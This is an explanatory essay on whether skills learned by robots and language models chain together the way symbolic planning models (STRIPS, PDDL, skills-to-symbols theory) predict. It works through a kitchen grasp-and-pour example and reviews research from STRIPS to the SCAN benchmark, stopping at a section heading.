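# Do the skills of learned agents combine the way symbolic action models assume?

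## What symbolic action models assume about skills

A symbolic action model lists an agent's skills and, for each one, what must be true before the skill will work and what the skill changes. A skill is any behaviour the agent can carry out as a unit on command, such as grasping a cup or filling in a form. A program called a planner can use this list to work out which sequences of skills will reach a goal before the agent acts. Researchers in artificial intelligence have built planners this way since about 1970.

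In the early systems, engineers programmed the skills and wrote the descriptions to match. Many current agents learn their skills through training instead. These include language models, web agents that click through online shops, and neural networks that steer a robot arm from camera images, and nobody gave them a list of conditions and effects. Their skills may still combine the way an action model would predict. This matters because nobody can test every combination. *VLAs Execute, Code Recovers* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, points out that ten skills already allow 5,040 sequences of four different skills. Ten short descriptions cover all of those sequences if the skills fit an action model, but if they don't, tests of single skills could reveal little about what the agent can do with several.

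### STRIPS and PDDL

Most action models descend from STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, which planned for a wheeled robot that pushed boxes between rooms. STRIPS (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) represented the state of the world as a set of logical statements and gave each skill a precondition, a list of statements to delete and a list of statements to add. For example, push(k, m, n), which pushes object k from place m to place n, requires the robot and the object to be at m. It deletes those two statements and adds that both are at n.

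A kitchen with one full cup and one empty bowl is enough to show how symbolic action models work. A predicate is a yes-or-no property of objects, and a model's vocabulary is the set of predicates available to it. The kitchen example has two skills and needs five predicates: hand_empty, on_table(cup), holding(cup), full(cup) and filled(bowl).

| Skill | Precondition | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
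| grasp(cup) | hand_empty, on_table(cup) | holding(cup) | hand_empty, on_table(cup) |
| pour(cup, bowl) | holding(cup), full(cup) | filled(bowl) | full(cup) |

The state is the set of facts that currently hold, and any fact missing from the set counts as false. When a skill runs, the new state comes from the old one by a single formula, which Sartor, Oddi and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Evolving Symbolic Representations for Autonomous Systems*, give in this form (with their symbols simplified):

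$$s' = (s - \text{deletes}) \cup \text{adds}$$

Suppose the goal is filled(bowl) and the starting state is {hand_empty, on_table(cup), full(cup)}. The robot cannot pour yet because it is not holding the cup. It can grasp the cup, and by the formula the state becomes {holding(cup), full(cup)}. Both preconditions of pouring now hold, and pouring yields {holding(cup), filled(bowl)}, which contains the goal. So "grasp, then pour" is a plan. The plan depends on full(cup) remaining true after grasping, although the description of grasping does not mention it.

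The usual notation today is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which a committee devised for a planning competition in 1998. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, wanted a language for the "physics" of a domain and nothing else: which actions are possible and what they do, with no advice on when to use them. In PDDL the second skill looks like this:

```
(:action pour
  :parameters (?c ?b)
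  :precondition (and (holding ?c) (full ?c))
  :effect (and (filled ?b) (not (full ?c))))
```

The names with question marks are placeholders for particular objects. Instead of a separate delete list, the effect uses "not" to mark the facts that the action makes false. PDDL also allows conditional effects, which happen only if some further fact holds, but the scheme is otherwise the same as in 1971.

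### Three assumptions, and why plans follow from them

The formula always gives an answer. Whether the world agrees with the answer depends on three assumptions about the skills.

One assumption is that the preconditions are complete, meaning that the skill works whenever they hold. Even the standard textbook example fails this test. In the "blocks world", a robot can pick up a block if its gripper is empty and nothing sits on top of the block. *Metaphysics of Planning Domain Descriptions* (Srivastava, Russell and Pinto, 2016) points out that a real arm also needs an unobstructed path to the block, which depends on the shapes and positions of everything nearby. By the paper's account, the textbook description fits only a robot that is infinitely tall or hangs from an infinitely high ceiling, and that lifts blocks by suction or magnetism. Logicians use the term "qualification problem" for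 the difficulty of listing every circumstance that might stop an action from working.

Symbolic action models also assume that a skill's effects depend only on the symbolic state. If two situations agree on every predicate in the vocabulary, the skill must have the same effect on those predicates in both. How the agent got there, or which way up a cup is, cannot matter unless some predicate records it.

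Symbolic action models also assume persistence, meaning that whatever a skill's effects do not mention stays as it was. In *STRIPS, a retrospective* (1993), Fikes and Nilsson, who invented STRIPS, call this the "STRIPS assumption" and count it as arguably their key technical contribution. It answered the frame problem in logic. A logical rule that painting a box changes its colour does not imply that painting leaves the box where it was, so that needs a rule of its own. With M actions and N properties, this takes almost M × N extra rules (*The Frame Problem*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), all of which persistence replaces with one convention.

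The convention works only if the effect lists are complete. In an example from the PDDL manual, someone carries a briefcase with a paycheck inside from home to the office. If the description of the move mentioned only the briefcase, it would imply that the paycheck was still at home, so the manual's version includes a conditional effect that also moves every object in the briefcase.

Given the three assumptions, one can prove that skills chain. Vladimir Lifschitz published the theorem in 1987, and Abdulaziz and Lammich (2020), in *AI Planning Languages Semantics*, formalised it so that a computer could check every step of the proof. In their version, a skill's description is sound if, in every state where the precondition holds, the skill runs, every added fact is true afterwards, every deleted fact is false (unless the skill also adds it), and every other fact keeps its value. The theorem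 is that if every description is sound and the model's starting state is accurate, every plan that is valid in the model will run in the world and end in a state where the model's predictions are true.

The proof, in *Theory Lifschitz_Consistency*, is by induction on the length of the plan. The model's state matches the world at the start, so if the first skill's precondition holds in the model, it also holds in the world, and the skill runs. Because the skill's description is sound, the updated model state matches the new state of the world. The same argument then applies to the rest of the plan, which is one step shorter. This approach is attractive because the only empirical work is checking each description separately, with no need to test combinations of skills.

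An action model is sound if every plan it predicts will work does work when executed. It is complete if it contains a plan for everything the skills can achieve. A model whose preconditions are so strict that they almost never hold can be sound but nearly useless.

### Skills learned by a network

A footnote in Fikes and Nilsson's 1971 paper distinguishes an operator, the description of a skill that the planner applies to its model, from the "action routine" that makes the robot move. When the robot, Shakey, carried out a plan, it often reached a different state from the one the planner had expected from the operators. So the team added an execution monitor. It worked backwards from the goal to find which facts had to be true after each step for the rest of the plan to succeed, then checked them during execution. If the facts needed for the next step didn't hold, the monitor searched for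 an earlier point in the plan from which to resume, and requested a new plan if it found none.

A symbolic description matches the underlying routine less closely when the skill is neural. The routine is then a policy, a function that maps raw input (such as camera pixels or the text of a web page) to the next movement or keystroke. The policy does not check whether holding(cup) is true. Whether it succeeds from a given starting point depends on the whole input and on what its training data contained.

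*Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning* (2026), a paper on robot learning, defines the success region of a policy as the set of starting observations from which the policy reaches its sub-goal with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is a small tolerated failure rate. A chain of skills is then reliable only if every skill starts inside its own success region. A precondition also describes a set of low-level states. The symbol holding(cup), for example, stands for all the arrangements of arm, hand and cup that pass some test for holding. The action model is right about pouring if that set, restricted to full cups, lies inside the success region of the pouring policy. If part of the set lies outside the success region, the model permits pouring in some states where the policy fails with probability greater than ε.

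The region also has no sharp edge, so a precondition has to impose a cutoff. A pouring policy might succeed 98% of the time with an upright cup, 80% with a slight tilt and 20% with a large one. The slight tilt is outside the region if ε is 0.05 but inside it if ε is 0.25.

A skill's measured reliability also depends on the state in which its tests begin. A clean start is a state like those on which the skill was trained or tested, and a chained start is the state in which the previous skill left the world. *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (2026) reports robot skills that are competent from clean starts but unreliable from chained ones. Making the correct predicate true does not guarantee that the rest of the task will succeed. In one set of ten trials in *Learning to Compose* (2026), the predicate for a mug being on its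 plate became true all ten times, but the full goal, of which the mug was one part, came true only once.

### Carrying out a plan and choosing one

People who ask whether an agent's skills are "compositional" may mean either that it can execute skills in a sequence someone else chose or that it can choose the sequence itself. In STRIPS, a planner chose the sequence and separate action routines executed it, so there was little need to ask which ability was meant. A language model asked to complete an errand does both at once, so a failed errand does not show which of the two went wrong. The model may have tried to pour before grasping the cup, or it may have chosen the right order and then poured badly.

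An action model describes what happens when skills are executed. If the model is sound, any plan that is valid in it works regardless of who found it, so an agent's failure to think of the right plan is not evidence against the model. An agent can also write plans that are flawless according to the model but use skills that fail when chained.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, built a test that isolates execution in language models. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned whole numbers to common five-letter words. On every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. The models had to answer at once, without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below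 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns. Models that could reason first did far better, and GPT-5 managed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. Although reasoning models overcame that particular limit, the experiment's design is sound, and it still shows that a model can fail a long task through poor execution, even when it has the plan and each step is easy on its own.

Many benchmarks test the two abilities together, so a low score on a combined task is evidence against an action model only if the agent was attempting a sequence that the model predicts will work.

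### The product rule and a cup held by the rim

Real skills sometimes fail even under good conditions, so a realistic model gives each skill a success rate. The natural prediction for a chain of skills is the product of their success rates (the product rule). Two skills that each work 95% of the time should both work about 90% of the time, and $t$ steps that each succeed with probability $p$ should all succeed with probability $p^t$. The composition gap is how far the success rate on a combined task falls below the rate predicted from its parts.

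For grasping and pouring, probability theory guarantees only this:

$$P(\text{both}) = P(\text{grasp}) \times P(\text{pour} \mid \text{grasp succeeded})$$

The product rule replaces the last factor with pouring's success rate from clean starts. With two skills, the rule is exact when pouring succeeds as often from the states that successful grasps leave behind as it does from clean starts. This holds whenever pouring has the same chance of success in every state that satisfies its precondition, which is the second of the three assumptions restated for skills that sometimes fail. In longer chains, each later skill must succeed as often after all the earlier steps have succeeded as it does from clean starts. The rule also assumes that the agent gets one attempt at each skill and cannot repair a mistake.

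Suppose the robot grasps the cup in 95% of attempts and pours successfully in 95% of attempts from clean starts, in which a technician has placed the cup in the gripper with the fingers around its side. The rule predicts that the robot will complete both steps in 0.95 × 0.95, or 90%, of attempts. Suppose also that 30% of the successful grasps hold the cup by its rim, and that pouring always fails from a rim grasp. In 1,000 attempts, the robot then grasps the cup 950 times, 285 by the rim and 665 by the side. It pours successfully in 95% of those 665 cases, or about 632. The true success rate is 63%, so the composition gap is 27 percentage points.

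Each skill would still succeed 95% of the time in its own test. The grasping test checked whether holding(cup) was true, and it was. Chaining the skills failed more often because holding(cup) covers two kinds of state from which pouring succeeds at very different rates, and the technician's clean starts included only one of them. *Learning to Compose* uses a related measure, the difference between isolated and chained success. For the pouring skill, this is 95% minus 66.5%, or 28.5 points.

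Adding a new predicate, held_by_side(cup), as a precondition of pouring makes the model's forecast correct again. A successful grasp makes the predicate true 70% of the time, so a grasp attempt makes it true with probability 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665. The forecast for the chain is now 0.665 × 0.95, or 63%.

In plain STRIPS, which has no probabilities, the repair is more awkward. Grasping cannot list held_by_side(cup) as an effect, because the effect often fails to appear. Leaving it out avoids false predictions but makes the model incomplete, since it then contains no plan for filling the bowl. If the robot responds to a more specific command, an engineer can split grasping into two skills, one for the side and one for the rim. Otherwise the robot can check its grip and try again. If it can always put the cup back and the second try is as likely to work as the first, one retry raises the chance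 of a side grasp to about 89% and the success rate of the whole chain to 84%. The old vocabulary gave no reason to retry, because the grasp already counted as a success.

The gap can also be negative, with a chain of skills succeeding more often than the rule predicts. Suppose half of all kitchens are well lit and half are dim, and that grasping and pouring both always work in good light and never in bad. Each skill succeeds 50% of the time, so the rule predicts 25% for the chain, but the chain succeeds 50% of the time because the kitchens that allow the grasp also allow the pour. Something like this may explain a result in *Mind2Act World* (2026), a benchmark that scores robot systems on reasoning tasks, on physical tasks and on tasks that need both. It measures its composition gap against the product of the first two success rates. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which succeeds in 52.7% of the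 reasoning episodes and 39.0% of the physical ones, that product is 20.5%. But three of the neural robot policies in the comparison beat their products. One of them, π0.5, completes 3.6% of the combined episodes, where the rule would predict 0.4%. I would not rely on the exact ratio at rates that low, but the direction is clear enough. The absence of a gap, or a negative one, does not show that skills are independent.

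### The choice of vocabulary

Grasping and pouring failed to compose when the vocabulary had five predicates but composed when it had six, although the robot was the same. A failure to compose is always relative to a vocabulary, so a report of one is incomplete unless it names the predicates.

Srivastava and his co-authors formalize this. They take an exact model of a robot that picks up and places blocks, and delete the predicate that records whether a block is in the gripper. In the simplified model, placing a block moves it if the robot has just picked it up and otherwise leaves it where it was. The symbolic state is the same in both cases, so the action's effect depends on history. They also prove that if a simplification keeps every predicate that appears in some action's precondition, the simplified model still predicts correctly, whatever else it drops. The five-predicate kitchen model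 failed because it omitted held_by_side(cup), a real precondition of pouring. However, their proof starts from a world that a STRIPS-like language already describes exactly. Nobody has such a description for a trained policy, although researchers have found ways to derive exact symbols for some robot skills.

Whether most facts persist through an action also depends on the vocabulary used to describe them. The philosopher Jerry Fodor showed this by inventing a predicate, "fridgeon", which is true of a particle whenever Fodor's fridge is switched on. Flipping the switch then changes a property of every particle in the universe, and it is no longer true that most actions leave most things unchanged. Nobody would plan with fridgeons, but it is hard to state the principle that rules them out, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Ordinary predicates can mislead in less obvious ways.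 *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2021) mentions a simulator in which block a counts as being on block b if the two share horizontal coordinates and a is higher, even if a is hanging in the air.

One objection is that if every failure can be blamed on a missing predicate, no evidence could ever show that an agent's skills do not compose. For example, a model with a predicate called pour_will_work, defined as true exactly when pouring would succeed, can never be wrong about pouring. The objection is correct, but we can still count how much must be added to the model to account for the failures.

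Adding predicates makes a model larger and harder to build. A vocabulary of n yes-or-no facts distinguishes up to $2^n$ states, so each new fact can double the number. Each new predicate also needs a test to determine its value from camera images or a web page, and every skill that affects it needs a longer description. Srivastava and colleagues consider adding predicates for which blocks obstruct which others. Working out the required geometry for every combination of objects and places takes a lot of computation, and it becomes infeasible when the places include all the poses of a real robot.

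The larger loss is in compression. The philosopher Gareth Evans imagined a toy language with ten names and ten predicates, which makes a hundred sentences. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) uses it to contrast two models of a speaker. One builds each sentence's meaning from the meanings of its two parts, and the other has a separate rule for each sentence. The models agree on all hundred sentences, but when an eleventh name is added, the first immediately extends to ten new sentences while the second extends to none.

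Action models can be tested the same way, by whether an added predicate predicts the outcome of chains that haven't been tried. Ten skills give 90 ordered pairs of different skills, and an engineer who adds a separate predicate for each failing pair will end up with a model that fits everything already tried but can't predict anything else. The predicate held_by_side(cup) might be only a patch for one pair. Or it might also predict, with no further trials, when the robot can hang the cup on a hook or hand it to someone by the rim, in which case one extra predicate covers several chains.

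## Robot skills whose symbols can be derived exactly

An engineer who adds a predicate after each failure cannot tell when the vocabulary is complete, but for some robot skills the right vocabulary can be derived from the skills themselves. *Constructing Symbolic Representations for High-Level Planning* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2014) showed that symbols for the preconditions and effects of an agent's skills are necessary and sufficient for planning with those skills. *From Skills to Symbols* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2018) presents the full theory and applies it to a simulated room, a computer game and a real robot.

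### Checking a plan with sets of states

The theory treats each skill $o$ as an "option", a reinforcement learning format with three parts. The policy produces the movements. The initiation set $I_o$ contains the low-level states in which the agent can start the skill. The termination condition gives the probability that the skill stops on reaching a given state. A symbol names a set of low-level states.

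The image of a skill from a set $X$ of starting states is the set of all states in which it might end:

$$\text{Im}(X, o) = \{s' : P(s' \mid s, o) > 0 \text{ for some } s \in X\}$$

When the robot pours after grasping, for example, the image of grasping contains every state from which it might have to start pouring. A plan is feasible if the agent is certain to be able to start every skill in it. The theory ends each plan with a dummy skill that does nothing and can start only in a goal state, so a feasible plan is also certain to reach the goal.

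In the earlier "grasp, then pour" example, suppose that every cup is full, 10 cm tall and 30 to 50 cm from the robot, and that grasping spills nothing.

1. Grasping can start at any distance from 20 to 60 cm. The range 30–50 lies inside 20–60, so the robot can certainly start.
2. Grasping ends with the fingers 3 to 6 cm above the base of the cup. This range is the image.
3. Pouring can start with the fingers 2 to 7 cm above the base. The range 3–6 lies inside 2–7, so the robot can certainly start pouring.
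4. Pouring always ends with the bowl filled, so its image lies inside the goal set.

If grasping sometimes ends with the fingers at the rim, 9 to 10 cm up, part of the image falls outside pouring's initiation set. The plan then fails the test, even if rim grasps are rare.

For a plan of any length, let $Z_0$ be the set of starting states and let $Z_j = \text{Im}(Z_{j-1}, o_j)$. The plan is feasible exactly when $Z_{j-1} \subseteq I_{o_j}$ at every step $j$. An agent that can name each initiation set and compute each image can therefore test any plan's feasibility. The symbols are also necessary because the test is exact. If a vocabulary had only one symbol for side grips and rim grips, an agent using it would reach the same conclusion about a plan that leads to one and a plan that leads to the other, and would be wrong about one of them. This argument covers every possible set of starting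 states, so a robot that only ever starts from a few of these sets may need fewer symbols.

Konidaris and colleagues assume that the agent can tell whether a skill can start in its current state. A hand-written controller often includes such a check. A neural policy produces movements from any input, so its initiation set has to be the set of states from which it succeeds, and someone must estimate that set.

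### Two kinds of skill with simple images

An image can be arbitrarily hard to describe. For example, a skill might send each starting state to a different, unrelated end state, and then only an endless list could describe the image. The theory is useful because two common kinds of skill have simple images.

A subgoal option ends in the same set of states wherever it starts, so a single effect set, containing every state in which the skill can end, can replace its separate images from different sets of starting states. In the strict version of this condition, the effect set equals every one of those images. In the looser version, they may differ, but only in ways that don't change which skills can start next. Some skills meet the condition only after an engineer splits them. For example, "walk through the door you are facing" leads to different rooms, so it must be split into a separate skill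 for each door.

With subgoal options, the planner needs only a graph with an arrow from one skill to another whenever the effect set of the first lies inside the initiation set of the second. Ten such skills require 100 tests, one for each ordered pair, counting each skill followed by itself. Those tests are enough to determine whether the skills in a sequence of any length can be run in order, including all 5,040 sequences of four different skills.

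Few skills reset the whole world, though. A robot that picks up a cup leaves the bowl alone. An abstract subgoal option sets some low-level variables, which the paper calls its mask, and leaves the rest unchanged. Its image is

$$\text{Im}(X, o) = \text{Effect}(o) \cap \text{Project}(X, \text{mask}(o))$$

where "Project" discards whatever $X$ specified about the variables in the mask and keeps everything else. This is the persistence assumption applied to raw variables, and it leads to STRIPS-like operators. The procedure first groups variables that exactly the same skills change, and calls each group a factor. It then creates symbols for what each skill's effect set implies about each factor. An operator adds the symbols for its skill's effects and deletes older symbols about the factors it overwrites. If a skill overwrites only part of what a symbol describes, a weaker symbol about the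 untouched part replaces it. For the preconditions, the procedure searches for combinations of symbols whose shared states all lie inside the initiation set.

Konidaris and colleagues prove that under the strict condition, the symbolic state predicted after any plan represents exactly the low-level states the agent could be in. Under the looser condition, it may represent a different set of states but still correctly determines which skills can start. The paper reserves "sound" for the first kind of model and calls the second "suitable", but with either kind, every plan that the model predicts will work does work. When the factors in an effect set are not independent, meaning that the possible values of one depend on the values of others, the procedure needs a symbol for every combination of them, and the description can become exponentially larger than the number of skills.

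### From sets to probabilities

The paper's first test was the "playroom", a simulated room in which an agent moves an eye, a hand and a marker over objects such as buttons and a bell. Moving the hand over a button meets only the looser condition, because the hand stops at a slightly different point depending on the direction it came from. The researchers wrote the initiation and effect sets by hand, and a short program converted them to PDDL in about half a second. An ordinary planner then found a 13-step plan in under 3 milliseconds, while a simple search using the sets directly took more than 3 seconds.

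The researchers also tried to learn the sets from 5,000 positive and negative examples for each skill, and judged the results unsuitable for building a model. Moving the hand over a button leaves it within 0.05 units of the button, and the hand must be within that same distance to press it. If the learned effect set is slightly too wide, or the learned initiation set slightly too narrow, the effect set no longer fits inside the initiation set, and the model rejects a plan that works.

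*Symbol Acquisition for Probabilistic High-Level Planning* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2015) replaced the sets with probability distributions, and the 2018 paper develops this version. The chance that an agent can carry out a plan of $n$ skills is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{n} \int P(s \in I_{o_j})\, Z_{j-1}(s)\, ds$$

where $Z_{j-1}$ is now the distribution of states after the first $j-1$ skills have run. Each term is the probability that the next skill can start from where the previous ones left the world. In the kitchen, where 30% of successful grasps hold the rim, the term for pouring is 0.70. If the distribution of end states does not depend on where a skill starts, each term depends only on a pair of neighbouring skills. Multiplication is then still a valid way to forecast a long chain, but the numbers to multiply come from pairs of skills, not from tests of each skill from clean starts.

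With this version, a computer program and a robot learned their models from experience:

| Test | Skills | State variables | Skill runs used for learning | Resulting model | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playroom | 20 | 33 | none for the final model, built by hand | 20 symbols | 2–3 ms |
| Treasure Game | 9 | 9 | 4,000 | 30 symbols, 345 rules | 35–181 ms |
| Robot with bottle | 10 | 30, after compression | 167 | 12 operators | 4–5 ms |

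In the Treasure Game, a player must find a key, unlock a door, fetch treasure and return to the start. The program split the nine skills into 39 narrower ones by grouping its experience of them by outcome. Under one rule, a jump to the left has a 53% chance of reaching a ledge and a 47% chance of ending on the floor. Many of the 345 rules concern positions the player can never occupy. The shortest full solution takes 42 skill executions, or about 3,800 low-level moves.

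The robot moved a bottle between a cooler and a cupboard. It could open either container only with both hands free. The open cupboard door blocked a light switch, and the light inside the cupboard blinded the camera. The learned model contained these dependencies, although nobody had written them into the skills. When the bottle was in the cooler, the robot opened the cooler, drove to the cupboard, switched off the light and opened the door, and only then went back for the bottle. The model also contained errors, such as a 4% chance that driving to the cupboard would flip the light switch, which came from one faulty compressed image.

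These results show that a robot with suitable skills can derive a usable vocabulary from little data. They are weaker evidence about trained agents, because engineers wrote all the skills and put visual markers on the objects, and each skill could start only when its conditions held. The paper gives planning times and pictures of two executed plans, but no success rate over repeated runs. The vocabulary also applies to only one room. It has no symbol for a bottle in the cupboard, because the room has a single bottle and the robot can infer that it is in the cupboard whenever it is neither in the cooler nor in the robot's hand. That inference would no longer be valid with a second bottle.

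### Skills that a robot taught itself

Oddi, Rasconi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning High-Level Planning Symbols from Intrinsically Motivated Experience*, applied the deterministic procedure to learned skills. Their system, GRAIL, lets a humanoid robot discover events it can cause and practise causing each one until it does so reliably. It also learns to predict which starting conditions will let a skill succeed, and this supplies the missing initiation sets. The robot was tested on a row of six bulbs that light up when touched, some only under certain conditions. The researchers used data from a skill only once it had stopped failing, so unreliable skills could not have caused any of the errors they found.

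One error came from using a standard decision-tree learner to describe sets. In one scenario, touching bulb 1 lit both bulb 1 and bulb 2, but the derived operator switched bulb 2 off. The learner keeps only as many variables as it needs to tell positive examples from negative ones. Bulb 1 alone was enough to recognise the skill's end states, so the tree left out bulb 2. Because the mask correctly recorded that the skill changed bulb 2, the procedure deleted "bulb 2 is on" but had no symbol with which to add it back. A tighter description, which recorded the range of every changed variable, corrected the operator.

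The other error came from the procedure rather than the learner. The procedure creates symbols only from the effects of skills, so it can miss facts that the environment brings about but no skill can. In a different scenario, bulb 1 lit only if bulb 2 was off. The environment switched the bulbs off from time to time, but no skill could, so the procedure never produced a symbol for "bulb 2 is off", and neither way of describing sets could capture the precondition. Similarly, in the kitchen, pouring depends on the cup being full, but neither grasping nor pouring fills it, so the procedure would never generate full(cup).

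Oddi and colleagues say they did not use neural networks to describe the sets because the procedure must repeatedly drop variables from a set. This is easy with a decision tree, but there is no obvious way to do it with thousands of network weights.

### When the symbols leave something out

Some skills have no simple image. Konidaris and colleagues give the example of a robot that plans a path for its arm around the objects in front of it. Whether a path exists depends on the exact geometry of the scene, and the hand's final position can depend on where it started. They call this problem "fundamental and intractable" and expect to need approximate symbols, perhaps with a low-level planner that can reject a symbolic plan.

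How much an approximation slows planning depends on how often the planner must start again. Bacchus and Yang (1991), in *The Downward Refinement Property*, studied planners that first solve a simplified problem and then fill in the details. If a simplified kitchen model ignores holding(cup), for example, "pour" is a complete abstract plan, and the planner refines it by adding "grasp" before it. A hierarchy has the downward refinement property if, whenever a problem has a detailed solution, every abstract solution can be refined into one. The planner then never has to discard an abstract plan and look for another. The same is true with a model that is sound for an agent's skills, since the agent can execute every plan in it.

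In a later paper, *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, Bacchus and Yang note that few hierarchies in practice have the property, and they calculate how its absence affects search. They assume that each plan has probability $p$ of being refinable to the next level and that there are $B$ candidate refinements. Search is fast if $p = 1$. It is also fast if $p$ is below $1/B$, because plans that cannot be completed fail within a few levels. Between these values, many such plans last for several levels before they fail, and the extra work grows exponentially with the number of levels. Since $B$ is usually large, most hierarchies without the property fall in this range. In their experiments, planning with abstraction was sometimes slower than planning without it.

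Writing the uncertainty into the model does not always help. Srivastava and colleagues removed the gripper predicate from a blocks model. Suppose that model now lists two possible results of placing a block, that it moves and that it stays put. The list is correct, but no plan is guaranteed to move any block, so a solvable problem has become unsolvable. They recommend a different notation, "angelic" nondeterminism, for outcomes that the agent can choose. If the robot can choose whether to grasp a cup by the side or the rim, the model can list both grips and still guarantee that a good one is available, which it could not do if the grip were a matter of luck.

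They also prove that missing facts make an action's result depend on history if and only if some sequence of actions can leave the agent only in states where an outcome listed by the model is impossible. Suppose a model lists both a filled and an unfilled bowl as possible results of pouring from holding(cup), but the bowl never fills when the robot grips the cup by the rim. The list is still correct as long as some side grips always remain possible too. But if the robot takes the cup off a hook, which it can do only by the rim, the bowl cannot fill, and the list is wrong for that sequence.

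Their remedy uses two programs. One finds a plan in the symbolic model, and the other checks it against the detailed model. If the plan fails, the checker returns a fact that rules it out, such as one block being in the way of another, and the first program plans again.

### Training skills to fit given symbols

The methods described so far take the skills as given and look for symbols. In *Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning*, Silver, Athalye and colleagues (2022) instead chose the predicates first and trained neural skills to make them true. Their system cuts demonstrations into segments wherever a predicate about contact changes, and groups segments with the same symbolic effects into one skill. The skill's preconditions are the facts that held at the start of every segment in its group.

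Each skill has a policy that can aim for different end states and a second network, a sampler, that proposes them. The skills aren't trained to end in a narrow set of states, as a subgoal option is, because a predicate such as Grasped(robot, stick) covers many grips and the best one depends on what comes next. To press a distant button with the stick, for example, the robot should hold it lower down. The planner uses only the symbols to find a sequence of skills, then tries it in a simulator. If a skill fails, the sampler proposes another end state. If repeated attempts fail, the planner tries another sequence.

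After 1,000 demonstrations, the system solved between 83.6% and 99.4% of new tasks in each of four simulated environments. A single network trained to imitate the demonstrations solved between 0.2% and 23.8%. This comparison somewhat favors the symbolic system, since the imitating network had no simulator in which to try out actions before executing them. Two restricted versions of the system are more informative. Allowing only one proposed end state per skill lowered performance in all four environments. Allowing only one sequence of skills lowered performance in a coffee-making task. Because no predicate represented which way the pot was facing, the first plan never included turning it and failed whenever the handle was out of reach.

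The action model in this system is therefore not sound, but Silver and colleagues do not need it to be, because the symbols only narrow down which sequences to try. The system then tests those sequences in a simulator until one works. This requires an exact simulator and full knowledge of the state, which the experiments provided. An agent that has to act without first simulating its plans would not filter out the ones that fail.

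Silver and colleagues also needed a designer to supply the predicates, whereas the more recent SkillWrapper system uses a foundation model to invent them. An agent can also learn skills and symbols together. Konidaris (2015), in *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop*, proposed a loop in which the agent learns some skills, derives symbols for them, and then looks for further skills in the simpler problem that the symbols define. Each new set of skills requires new symbols. *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* (2025) instead starts from raw demonstrations, derives relational predicates from them, and trains neural skills to carry out plans written in those predicates.

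## Language models asked to combine commands and functions they know

Testing robot skills takes a lot of work because someone must find out where each one can start. A language model's skill can be as simple as a function on text, such as putting a word in capitals. Such a skill can start from any text, and a short program can compute the right answer for every combination. Researchers have used commands and functions like these to test whether a network that has two skills can combine them.

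### SCAN and the word "jump"

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks lack the systematicity of human thought. Anyone who understands "run", "jump" and "run twice" also understands "jump twice" without seeing an example. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) tested whether the recurrent networks of the time could do the same. These predecessors of today's language models read a sentence one word at a time and then produced an answer one symbol at a time.

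Lake and Baroni's dataset, SCAN, contains 20,910 commands made from 13 words. The network must translate each command into a sequence of actions, of which there are six kinds:

| Command | Correct sequence |
|---|---|
| jump | JUMP |
| jump left | LTURN JUMP |
| turn left twice | LTURN LTURN |
| jump opposite left and walk thrice | LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK |
| jump around right | RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP |

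A few rules generate every answer. Two of them are:

$$\text{translate}(x \text{ and } y) = \text{translate}(x)\ \text{translate}(y)$$

$$\text{translate}(x \text{ twice}) = \text{translate}(x)\ \text{translate}(x)$$

A network that had learned these rules from "walk" and "run" would need only the translation of "jump" to handle "jump twice". Lake and Baroni tried 180 network designs and divided the commands into training and test sets in several ways:

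| Commands in training | Commands in the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A random 80% | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| Those needing up to 22 actions | Those needing 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" alone, everything else in combination | "Turn left" in combination | 90.3% |
| "Jump" alone, everything else in combination | "Jump" in combination | 1.2% |

The networks needed surprisingly few examples when the test commands resembled the training commands. One design reached about 93% accuracy after training on a random 4% of the commands. But the networks failed almost completely on commands that combined "jump" with other words, although they had been trained on "jump" by itself many times.

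"Turn left" did better because its action, LTURN, also appears in the translations of other commands, such as LTURN WALK for "walk left". LTURN therefore appeared in many contexts during training, while JUMP appeared only as the answer to "jump". In one network, the internal representations of "run" and "look" had a cosine similarity of 0.73, where 1 means pointing in the same direction. The nearest command to "jump" had a similarity of only 0.15.

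Lake and Baroni added some combined "jump" commands to the training data to address the objection that the networks had no evidence that "jump" was the same sort of word as "run". With 8 of these commands, accuracy on other "jump" commands was 38.3%. It rose to 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. The networks picked up the pattern gradually, whereas a learner that had found the rule should have improved all at once.

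The network scored well on "turn left" but still made odd errors. In a typical run, all 45 errors were on commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to something else. The network correctly translated "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". A high score on combinations is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned a rule for combining.

*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that the SCAN benchmark does not necessarily test strong generalization. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), Baroni and Lake, writing with João Loula, criticised SCAN's original training and test splits in a follow-up and proposed new ones that rearranged familiar words into new phrases such as "jump around right". The networks looked more systematic on the new splits, but the three researchers still concluded that the networks did not learn compositionally.

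### Training a network to compose

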